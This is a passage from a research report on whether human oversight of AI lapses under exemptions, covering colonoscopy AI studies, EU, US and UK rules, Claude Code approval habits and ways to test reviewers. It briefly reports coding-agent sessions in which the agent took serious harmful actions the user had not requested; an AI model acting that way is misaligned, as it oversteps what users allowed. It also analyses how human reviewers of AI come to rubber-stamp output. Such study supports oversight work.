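Henry and East (February 2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed to a different result from Yokohama. Doctors had found more invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, in the rooms without AI. Henry and East suggested that the aid distracts doctors by drawing their attention to tiny, harmless growths.

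Okumura's team gave the figures in *Reply to Henry and East*. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| | Reported, with AI | Reported, without AI | Per 100 patients, with AI | Per 100 patients, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The reported percentages do not match the number of patients. They would match if they were percentages of all the growths doctors found, about 2,400 with AI and 1,700 without. An aid that finds hundreds of extra small adenomas makes the serious ones a smaller share of the total, even if doctors miss none of them. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears. The difference in cancers remains, but it is based on 47 cases.

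Okumura's team replied that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so the aid would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching missed. They also pointed out that the same doctors worked with and without AI throughout, so skills learned from the aid might have improved their unaided work.

The harm Henry and East describe would occur while the aid is on. If they are right, that harm is a serious objection to the aid, but it does not show that doctors become careless when the aid is off.

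### After the aid was removed in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues tested what happens when doctors stop using an aid altogether. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the aid, while they used it, and after the team took it away. The trial counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that Norway's quality registry uses because it doesn't require laboratory results.

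| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The aid helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate looks higher after the aid was removed than before they had it, but largely because doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last phase. The odds ratio, which compares each doctor with themselves, shows almost no change.

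For the experienced doctors, the interval rules out a fall as large as the main Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. Like the other two studies, the trial had no group that never used AI, so gradual improvement could have hidden some loss, especially among the less experienced doctors.

### Why the three studies disagree

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided examinations after exposure to AI | 648 | 2,356 | 1,521 |
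| Did doctors still use AI in other examinations? | Yes, on other days | Yes, in other rooms | No |
| What the study counted | Adenomas of any size | Adenomas of any size | Polyps of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided detection | Fell | No decline | No clear change |

Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo co-authored the Polish and Norwegian papers and the Japanese conference abstract, so the disagreement is not between rival groups. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may last only while doctors are using AI in some of their examinations. That would reconcile the Norwegian findings with the Polish ones, but it would not explain the Japanese findings, because doctors there kept using the aid for three years.

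The results may also depend on what was measured. In Poland, doctors found advanced adenomas no less often than before, so the fall in detection probably involved smaller growths. The Norwegian trial did not count growths under 5 mm, so it could have missed a similar fall. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the aid than without it. If they paid it little attention, they would have had little reliance on it to carry over once it was switched off.

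Habit is another possible explanation. The Polish aid was switched on and off by date, so doctors presumably worked with the same equipment and surroundings whether it was on or off. In Yokohama, only certain rooms had the aid. In the popcorn experiment, a habit weakened when the setting changed, so a habit of relying on the aid should carry over more easily to days without it in Poland. Nobody has tested this in colonoscopy.

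Changes in patients or working conditions are the simplest explanation for much of the fall in detection in the Polish study. Detection was low there even with the aid on, and neither of the two larger studies found a decline. The Polish result is a reason to run a proper trial, but it is weak evidence that using an aid makes doctors perform worse when it is switched off.

Reviews have not settled the question. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study offered direct evidence on unaided performance after exposure to AI, although the Japanese and Norwegian results had already appeared.

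### Lost skill or reduced vigilance

If the fall in Polish doctors' adenoma detection was real and AI caused it, the doctors might have lost some of their ability to recognise adenomas, or they might have kept that ability but searched less carefully. Only searching less carefully is inattention, so only that would count as spread.

The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI. They were practising unaided detection throughout, so their skill is unlikely to have faded from disuse within three months. Reduced vigilance is more plausible, but it would have to last from one day to the next, whereas drivers in the Gothenburg experiment were looking at the road normally again about 15 seconds after a request to take over.

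Experiments show that an aid can affect how people search even before their skill has had time to fade. Zhou describes an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when the aid was on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. Both experiments concern people who have or expect help, so neither shows how clinicians perform once they know they are working alone.

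Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by measuring unaided examinations before and after doctors start using AI.

| Measurement without AI | If doctors have lost skill | If doctors are less vigilant |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | They look at adenomas but don't recognise them | They search less of the image |
| Withdrawal time | Much the same, or longer | Probably shorter |
| Recovery after the aid is removed | Slow, and dependent on practice | Quick, once they know they must search alone |
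| Best effort on recorded videos with known polyps | Worse than before | As good as before |

Withdrawal time is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back. The Polish study had no data on it, which Zhou regards as an important gap. Even if withdrawal times had become shorter, the cause might have been a full schedule, so researchers would need to record workload as well. Norway's registry includes time spent removing polyps in withdrawal time, so Pedersen and colleagues could use only the times from patients who needed no treatment or biopsy.

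Measuring how quickly doctors' performance recovers requires detection rates by week, or by the number of examinations since the aid was removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their last-phase examinations an average of about four months after their AI-assisted ones. A dip of a week or two would hardly show in the average for the whole phase.

The two problems also need different remedies. Doctors who have lost skill need practice and teaching without the aid, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. The Polish doctors already had unaided days, so if they had become less vigilant, more such days would not necessarily have helped. More direct remedies for reduced vigilance would be regular feedback on their unaided detection rate, a minimum withdrawal time or a clear message that no software is checking the image.

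Whether doctors have become less vigilant or have lost skill would matter most if the aid failed suddenly, for instance after a cyberattack, a risk Catherine Menon raised in the comments collected by Science Media Centre. If they were only less vigilant, a hospital could tell them the aid was down and ask them to search more carefully. If they had lost the skill, a warning would not restore it, and the hospital might have to postpone examinations or bring in a second doctor.

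## Exemptions from human oversight of AI, and how far the evidence applies

Several governments now require people to check the output of some AI systems, and each also exempts some uses from this requirement. Companies that sell AI tools build similar exemptions into their products. Some of these exemptions let the user pay less attention, much as a hands-free mode does. Others let a regulator pay less attention and rely on the user to be more careful.

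### The EU's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system.

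This duty does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations originally had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to support that learning.

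The Act's requirements are strictest for people who use remote biometric identification, software that recognises individuals at a distance, for instance by matching a face on a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, allows the system's operator to be one of the two. It also says automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

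Article 14(5) lifts the two-person verification requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators therefore decide whether the exception applies, not the officer or the software company. The exception removes the requirement for separate verification altogether, rather than reducing it from two checks to one. The rest of Article 14 only ensures that an officer can disregard a match, though other laws may still oblige the officer to check a match before acting on it.

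### Systems that the EU does not count as high-risk

Article 6(3) removes whole systems from the high-risk class, so the oversight duty never reaches them. The European Commission's online text of *Article 6* lists four grounds. The provider must intend the system to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already finished
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
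- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The law firm Freshfields cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and hand over the documents if authorities ask. The 2026 regulation kept these duties but requires providers to register less information.

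Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider could not avoid the high-risk class by excluding risky uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its sales material. Having a human reviewer would not exempt the system either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that the Commission considers a system's intended purpose decisive, and a person's involvement does not change that purpose. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026).

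Article 6 also requires the Commission to delete any of the four grounds if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that people need the protection. If someone collected evidence that inattention spreads from exempt systems, it could therefore change the law.

### Medical software that the FDA does not review

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, explains the four criteria for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgment without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

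This exemption reduces the FDA's attention but not that of the clinician, who has to do the checking that the FDA does not. The developer first judges whether its product qualifies, and the FDA can disagree.

Studies of drug alerts give reason to doubt that clinicians will check the basis for the software's recommendations. The guidance lists drug-interaction warnings among the exempt functions, and doctors in the Sydney intensive care unit read fewer than half of their alerts, let alone the evidence behind them. Software that detects polyps is still regulated as a device because it analyses images.

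The FDA does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt from regulation, but it counts as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the agency cites only one paper for this, from 2004.

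The guidance is more lenient about software that recommends a single option. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This leniency could make automation bias worse, because a clinician has to choose from a list but can accept a single recommendation with a click. However, the guidance expects a professional to review and finalise the result.

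### Automated decisions in the UK

UK law used to prohibit making most significant decisions about people by automated means alone. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, allows many more. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

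An organisation may now take such a decision without a human reviewer, but it may use special categories of data, such as health records, only in limited circumstances, for example with explicit consent. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The exemption therefore lets the organisation delay human attention until after the decision and limit it to people who ask.

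The organisation has to work out whether it is using the exemption. A decision is automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define this phrase, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful.

The safeguards apply only when human involvement is *not* meaningful, which gives organisations a reason to keep a reviewer and describe the work as meaningful. Suppose a lender employs someone to confirm an AI system's loan refusals. At first this person reads each file, but a year later they confirm almost all of them unread. The decisions are now effectively automated, but the lender still treats them as human decisions and offers no safeguards. The reviewer's inattention would let errors through and also leave applicants without their route to correct them.

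The Act sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside the rule if an officer could reject the result, even if the officer never looked at it.

### Permissions for coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users to approve each command or file change. Users could also click "don't ask again", write a rule that allows a type of command, or bypass all prompts. In these cases the user decides what needs no review and remains responsible for the result.

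Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a different arrangement, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. A separate automated classifier allows safe actions and blocks those it considers irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user must approve actions manually again. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

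In every legal exemption described above, a legislature or company decides in advance which class of cases is exempt, whereas the classifier assesses each action separately.

### What approval habits show

Users let Claude Code do more without approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's usage data, as summarised in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

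Experienced users make more use of automatic approval, but the product permits it, so this is heavier use of an existing permission rather than spread beyond its conditions. Part of the increase may not reflect lower vigilance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may have taken time to choose the settings they wanted. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, which would leave more trusting users in the experienced group.

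Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they still watch to some extent, since interruptions should have fallen if automatic approval had made people stop watching. It doesn't show that they watch more closely than before, because users who have turned off approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while those who approve each command can refuse one instead.

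The rules that users write are harder to classify. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without review, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

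Suppose someone first allows one harmless command to run unchecked and later allows everything in Python. The new rule permits a dangerous Python program to run unchecked, which looks like spread when compared with the original rule. An auditor who checked only whether users followed their current settings would find no breach, much as the shuttle engineers found none after their idea of acceptable damage had shifted. Anthropic's figures do not show how many people widened their rules like this.

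The best evidence of spread comes from people who still had to approve every command when prompted. Users approve 97% of these prompts, but like a high override rate, that figure proves little by itself, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time.

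| | Dangerous command rejected |
|---|---|
| Early in a session | About 17% |
| After 50 or more prompts | About 5% |

People may reasonably skim routine commands, but this tacit permission does not cover dangerous ones. Testers who had approved many routine prompts missed dangerous prompts more often, which is consistent with habituation generalizing from routine prompts to dangerous ones. Tiredness could have the same effect. Anthropic also does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts might have been those who clicked fastest throughout.

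Repeated prompts during the session also account for only a small part of the inattention, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command at the start. They may have cared less than they would have at work because they were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, or they may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from other software.

One result suggests that the inattention has limits. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its command prompts. Plans look different from command prompts and take some reading, and in the security-warning experiment a distinct appearance seemed to limit habituation. However, people also reject plans because they want something else built, so vigilance does not explain the whole difference.

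### How AI reviewers compare with drivers and clinicians

Evidence from roads and hospitals should apply best to exemptions that put people in a similar position.

| | Drivers with a hands-free mode | Clinicians with drug alerts | People who review AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same person handle exempt and other cases? | Yes, often on one trip | Yes, minutes apart | Yes with coding agents; not always elsewhere |
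| Do the cases look alike? | Partly | Often almost identical | Often, especially command prompts |
| Can the person see the boundary? | Yes, on the instrument panel | Only by reading the alert | Rarely under the legal exemptions |
| How soon do errors show? | Seldom, but immediately | Hours later, or never | Anywhere from minutes to never |
| Do managers gain from faster review? | No, in private cars | To some extent | Often, and directly |

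Whether inattention spreads probably depends most on whether the same person handles both the exempt cases and those that still need full review. Habit and habituation can spread inattention only through someone who practises it on the first kind of case and can repeat it on the second. If a lender fully automates its small loans, staff who review only large ones never get used to approving small loans unread, but if staff still handle the small loans and are allowed to skim them, they practise skimming every day. An exemption that removes the reviewer altogether may therefore cause less spread than one that keeps a nominal reviewer, though it also lets through any error that even a quick look would have caught.

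Reduced attention is more likely to spread when exempt and non-exempt cases look alike, as they do with both drug alerts and coding agents. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous prompt differed from the safe ones only in the text of the command. In a benefits or lending office, exempt and non-exempt files might also appear on the same screen in the same layout.

The limits of an exemption are often harder to see than those of hands-free driving. A BlueCruise driver can check which mode is on, but a caseworker may never see the document in which a provider explained why its system is not high-risk. The FDA guidance allows one product to combine regulated and exempt functions, and none of the four criteria requires an on-screen label to show clinicians which are which. Coding agents do show the current mode, but it is hard to tell how much a rule allows when it names only Python.

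Slow feedback is another reason to expect spread, because people learn where a permission ends only if mistakes have visible consequences. If a coding agent deletes the wrong files, people notice quickly, but if it leaks a password, the leak might go unnoticed for months. In Britain, organisations will learn of errors in automated decisions mainly from complaints, and someone wrongly granted a loan has no reason to complain.

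AI review differs most from driving in that an employer can profit from inattention. Private motorists don't make money for anyone by looking at their phones, so the road studies could not measure the effect of this incentive. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review. One customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Auto mode replaces the prompts with an automated check, but a manager without such a check would have the same reason to let an exemption grow. The estimates from driving may therefore be too low for workplaces, although nobody has tested this.

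### Where each exemption could spread

The exception to two-person verification is most likely to spread between people and between types of case. The officers who use it may handle only exempt matches, so they would have little chance to carry the habit of skipping the second check into non-exempt work. But if one agency acts on matches without a second check and nothing seems to go wrong, others may decide the check is unnecessary. An agency exempt for border control could also start skipping the check in its other work.

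Under Article 6(3), inattention could spread from an exempt task to the decision that depends on it. For example, an employer might use a system to extract applicants' qualifications from their CVs before deciding whom to interview. The extraction might qualify as an exempt preparatory task if it involves no profiling. If the employer then stopped checking the results against the original CVs, an omitted degree would affect a decision that was supposed to involve human judgment. Employers could also start using the system to rank candidates, which the exemption does not cover.

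The FDA's exemption could let inattention spread from one tool to another. A clinician who finds ten functions in a record system reliable may trust an eleventh without checking the basis for its recommendations, as the theory of system-wide trust predicts. In the smart-home experiment, however, participants used an unreliable assistant less even when the others worked perfectly, at least when its failures were obvious. Inattention could also spread from planned care to emergencies if a hurried doctor consults software intended for unhurried decisions.

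In the UK, the main danger is that leaving automated decisions unreviewed makes it normal not to review decisions that are supposed to have a human reviewer. Staff who see their organisation accept thousands of automated results may wonder why they should examine the rest. This could happen even if they never handle the automated cases, because colleagues and managers can pass on the expectation that review is unnecessary.

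Reduced attention has the most ways to spread with coding agents. Users may carry the habit of quick approval to dangerous commands, to live systems or to another agent that has no classifier. They may also inspect the finished code less carefully, in which case reduced attention would have spread from approving commands to reviewing code. Auto mode blocks one of these ways because, while it is on, it suspends the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows all Python commands. The rules take effect again as soon as the user changes mode, and carryover could then do more harm because the classifier is no longer checking.

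### The case for reviewing less

All of this rests on the assumption that people would review carefully without an exemption. If they already approve nearly everything unread, the exemption does little to reduce oversight, and it may free attention for cases that need it.

Let *c* be the share of serious errors that people catch when they review everything, and *r* the share that they catch among the cases still subject to review under an exemption. Let *m* be the share of serious errors that fall into the exempt class, where nobody looks. The exemption catches more errors overall if

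$$(1 - m)\,r > c$$

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of serious errors when they check everything, and 10% of serious errors would fall into the exempt class. With the exemption, reviewers must catch more than two-thirds of the serious errors in the remaining cases to catch more overall. They would catch 67.5% of all serious errors if the extra time raised their rate on those cases to 75%, but only 49.5% if inattention spread and the rate fell to 55%.

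Evidence from medicine suggests that removing trivial cases can improve attention to serious ones. After the organisation studied by Wright and colleagues turned off its least severe alerts, clinicians accepted the most severe ones about 1.4 times as often as before. If an AI exemption caused a gain of that size, up to 28% of serious errors could go unreviewed and reviewers would still catch as many as they did without the exemption. This estimate is optimistic because other changes may have contributed to the gain. The Dutch intensive care trial also suggests that removing trivial cases helps, with similar uncertainty about the cause.

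The laboratory experiments on road hazards also give a reason to expect such a gain, because people missed far more hazards when hazards were rare. An exemption that removes safe cases makes serious errors a larger share of the remaining cases, so reviewers should be more likely to notice them.

Anthropic's experiment gives the strongest support for reducing human review, because it tested the classifier and people on the same dangerous commands. The table is calculated from its results.

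| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 that it allowed. If they had reviewed every command as well, and had behaved in the same way, they and the classifier together would have caught 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

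This result supports replacing a weak human check with a strong automated one, but not removing the human check without a replacement, which most of the legal exemptions allow. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of that gap.

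People may also use freed attention for something else. Drivers who no longer had to steer sometimes looked at a screen. At work, a manager may use the saved time to increase output. If developers produce 25% more code changes and their colleagues have the same number of hours for review, each change gets 20% less time. Even if nobody had formed a bad habit, people would then review less carefully at a stage the exemption didn't cover.

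Whether an exemption helps therefore depends heavily on how well people reviewed before it, which organisations seldom measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) considers how authorities could test compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has been trained about automation bias and has a button to stop the system, but not whether the reviewer catches 60% of serious errors or 14%. An exemption might be an improvement if the reviewer catches only 14%, but would be reckless if they catch 60%.

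## Writing and monitoring an oversight exemption

Careful drafting can make an exemption less likely to spread and make any spread easier to detect, though nobody can know beforehand whether it will spread. For example, a benefits office might use an AI system to recommend whether to renew each claim, with a caseworker checking every recommendation. The office might then plan to stop reviewing routine renewals that the system approves but keep reviewing every refusal. If inattention spreads, caseworkers will check refusals less carefully, and people will lose money they are entitled to.

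The procedure below has seven steps. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and most of the steps rest on inference.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State what is relaxed and what is not | Inference, supported by a tax audit |
| 2. Define a condition that software can check | Inference; some pharmacies already work this way |
| 3. Make exempt and other cases look and work differently | Experiments on security warnings, none on casework |
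| 4. Decide whether the same people handle both | Inference; nobody has compared the options |
| 5. Keep some unassisted work | Inference; the colonoscopy evidence is mixed |
| 6. Measure attention outside the exemption before it starts | Standard statistics; airports and a forensic laboratory use similar tests |
| 7. Set an expiry date and a threshold for withdrawal | Inference; pharmacy rules and US federal policy have similar terms |

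### State what is relaxed and what is not

The benefits office should state in writing that caseworkers need not check routine renewals that the system approves, but must still read the claimant's file before they confirm a refusal, a reduction or a suspension.

Pharmacy regulators have written exemptions of this kind. The Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *Technology-Assisted Technician Product Verification Programs* (2025) lets a trained technician, instead of a pharmacist, make the final check that a container holds the right drug. The pharmacist remains responsible for checking that staff entered the prescription correctly, that the drug suits the patient and that the patient gets advice. Pharmacies may not cut pharmacists' on-site hours and must redirect the time saved to clinical services. The benefits office could likewise reserve the saved hours for refusals, so that managers don't use them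 to raise everyone's targets.

This step fails when the remaining duty is vague, as happened in German tax offices. Software there screens income tax returns for risks and can issue an assessment without any official seeing the return. When it flags something, staff generally check only the flagged points, but by law they must also review a random sample of returns in full. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), an audit by the Rhineland-Palatinate court of auditors, examined 488 assessments from that sample and found defects in 293 of them (60%). Staff had reviewed them no more broadly or deeply than returns that required checks of only the flagged points.

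This is the closest real case to the benefits office, and reduced attention seems to have spread from partial reviews to full ones. But the auditors had no figures from before the software arrived, so staff may always have worked this way. The audit shows that an instruction to review cases "comprehensively" achieved little. The auditors wanted the tax authority to tell staff explicitly to request the necessary documents, not to skip items because the sums are small, and to record their reasoning.

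For the benefits office, reviewing a refusal could mean comparing the income figure with the original payslip, checking whether the claimant has replied to letters, and recording which fact justifies the refusal. If caseworkers stop doing this, they will request evidence less often and their notes will start to repeat the system's wording. In the German sample, staff had taken steps to establish the facts in only one in five cases.

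### Define a condition that software can check

"Routine" should be defined by criteria that software can check from the record, because a caseworker who has to judge whether each case is routine uses some of the attention the exemption is meant to save. The office could define a routine renewal as one where the claimant reports no change in income, household or address, the payment is within 5% of last year's, and a person has reviewed the claim in the past three years.

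In Iowa, a scanner compares the code on the drug container with the code on the prescription, and only a pharmacist may override an error. A Wisconsin pilot excluded any prescription for which someone had overridden the technology, according to the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Community Tech-Check-Tech Pilot Program Information*. The benefits office should likewise allow caseworkers to move a case out of the exempt class but never into it.

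Even a precise condition can fail if the data are wrong. In almost 40% of the cases the German auditors examined, the tax office had recorded taxpayers' information incorrectly, which weakened the software's ability to flag risks. The condition can also loosen over time if, for instance, someone raises the 5% limit to 10% to clear a backlog. The office's exempt share of renewals would then grow even though its claimants had not changed. The office should track that share every month and require the same approval for a new limit as for the original rule.

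Someone should also check a random sample of exempt renewals. Iowa requires pharmacists to recheck 1% of each technician's prescriptions every quarter, or 25 prescriptions, whichever is more. Wisconsin required a daily recheck of 5%. A small sample gives little assurance on its own. If one renewal in 100 were wrong, a sample of 25 would contain no errors 78% of the time.

### Make exempt and other cases look and work differently

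Exempt renewals should not appear in caseworkers' queues. When a caseworker opens a refusal, the screen should show the claimant's evidence first and ask the caseworker to enter an income figure before it shows the system's recommendation. Confirming a refusal should take more than one click.

The support for this comes from the security-warning experiments, which tested only a few seconds of attention to a message, so it is uncertain how well their findings apply to a 15-minute review. Caseworkers may also get used to the new screen and start pasting in the same reason each time. Identical explanations and steadily shorter reviews would be the first signs.

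### Decide whether the same people handle both

Most caseworkers will never see an exempt renewal, but whoever checks the random sample will see one correct approval after another and might start expecting refusals to be correct too. Giving the sample to a separate team avoids this, although a small office may not have enough staff.

Bavarian officials have disagreed over a similar choice. According to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023), a follow-up by the state's audit office, the finance ministry decided against special teams for randomly selected tax returns because no evidence from other states showed that such teams improved the work. The auditors replied that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so no comparison between states could be expected.

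The benefits office could gather some evidence itself by randomly choosing which caseworkers check renewals and comparing how well the two groups review refusals. If those who check renewals catch fewer errors in refusals, that would be a reason to assign the two tasks to different caseworkers.

### Keep some unassisted work

Each week, the office could give every caseworker a few randomly chosen claims without the system's recommendation. This might preserve their skill, but detection fell at the Polish endoscopy centres despite regular unaided work.

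A better reason for unassisted work is to measure how much caseworkers defer to the system. Suppose that when they cannot see its recommendation, they approve 10% of the claims it would have refused, but when they can see it, they approve only 2%. The gap suggests that they are deferring to the system. If the gap widens after the exemption starts, but not in a comparable office, inattention may be spreading.

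Caseworkers can get around this step by looking up the recommendation elsewhere. If they do, their supposedly unassisted decisions would agree with the system much more often than before.

### Plant known errors among the refusals

Real mistakes mostly go unnoticed, so the office cannot tell from ordinary records what share its caseworkers catch. It can measure that share by adding seeded test cases, which contain known errors, to the normal workload. In one such case, the system might appear to refuse a claim because it counted a one-time tax refund as monthly income. A caseworker who reverses the refusal has caught the error.

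The office could build these cases from old claims with the personal details changed. Two experienced people should agree on the right answer first, and the software must stop any letter or payment from going out.

Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some real bags, typically 1–4% of them. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and immediately learn whether the picture was a test. The method can detect small lapses. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which the detection rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload and then declined faster as the shift went on.

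Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether screeners' scores on test images reflect their real performance. They analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the images were more likely to pass the covert tests. However, screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, while their average score on the images approached or exceeded 90% in later years. A benefits office should also expect its caseworkers to catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

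Part of the reason may be that some test images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

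People handling documents notice fakes too. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, slips invented cases into its analysts' work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51. They spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, and one because a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a fake and fines them $1 for a wrong guess. It then uses their reasons to make the next cases more convincing, and the benefits office could do the same.

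Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, which is reassuring about the laboratory, but cases that everyone passes may be too easy to reveal a modest decline in attention. The benefits office should try out its test cases before using them and replace any that nearly everyone catches.

### Allow for the effect of testing on attention

Seeded cases can improve the attention they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target was rare, and people tend to miss rare targets. The researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In the final experiment, students' detection of the target that appeared most often in those trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection did not clearly improve for the target that appeared in only a fifth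 of them. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a target that never appeared in the extra trials.

A quarter of the trials in those experiments were extra, so the effect would probably be smaller in an office where 5% of refusals are tests. The office should still seed errors at the same rate before and after the exemption starts, and the comparison office should use the same rate, so that any boost largely cancels out. The office should also vary the errors, and could use one type only rarely. If caseworkers keep catching the common types but start to miss the rare one, they have probably learned what the tests look like.

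Testing might also limit the spread of reduced attention, but only while the testing continues. If the office renews the exemption because of good results and then stops testing, attention could fall with nobody measuring it. Some seeded tests should continue for as long as the exemption does.

### How many test cases the office needs

Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of seeded errors before the exemption, and the office wants to detect a fall to 80%. A comparison office without the exemption stays at 90%. The calculation uses the difference in differences, so there are four groups of test cases, one for each office in each period. The number needed in each group is

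$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \sum p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.43}{0.01} \approx 340$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a change when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). The square of their sum is 7.84. The δ is the fall to be detected, 0.10, and its square is 0.01.
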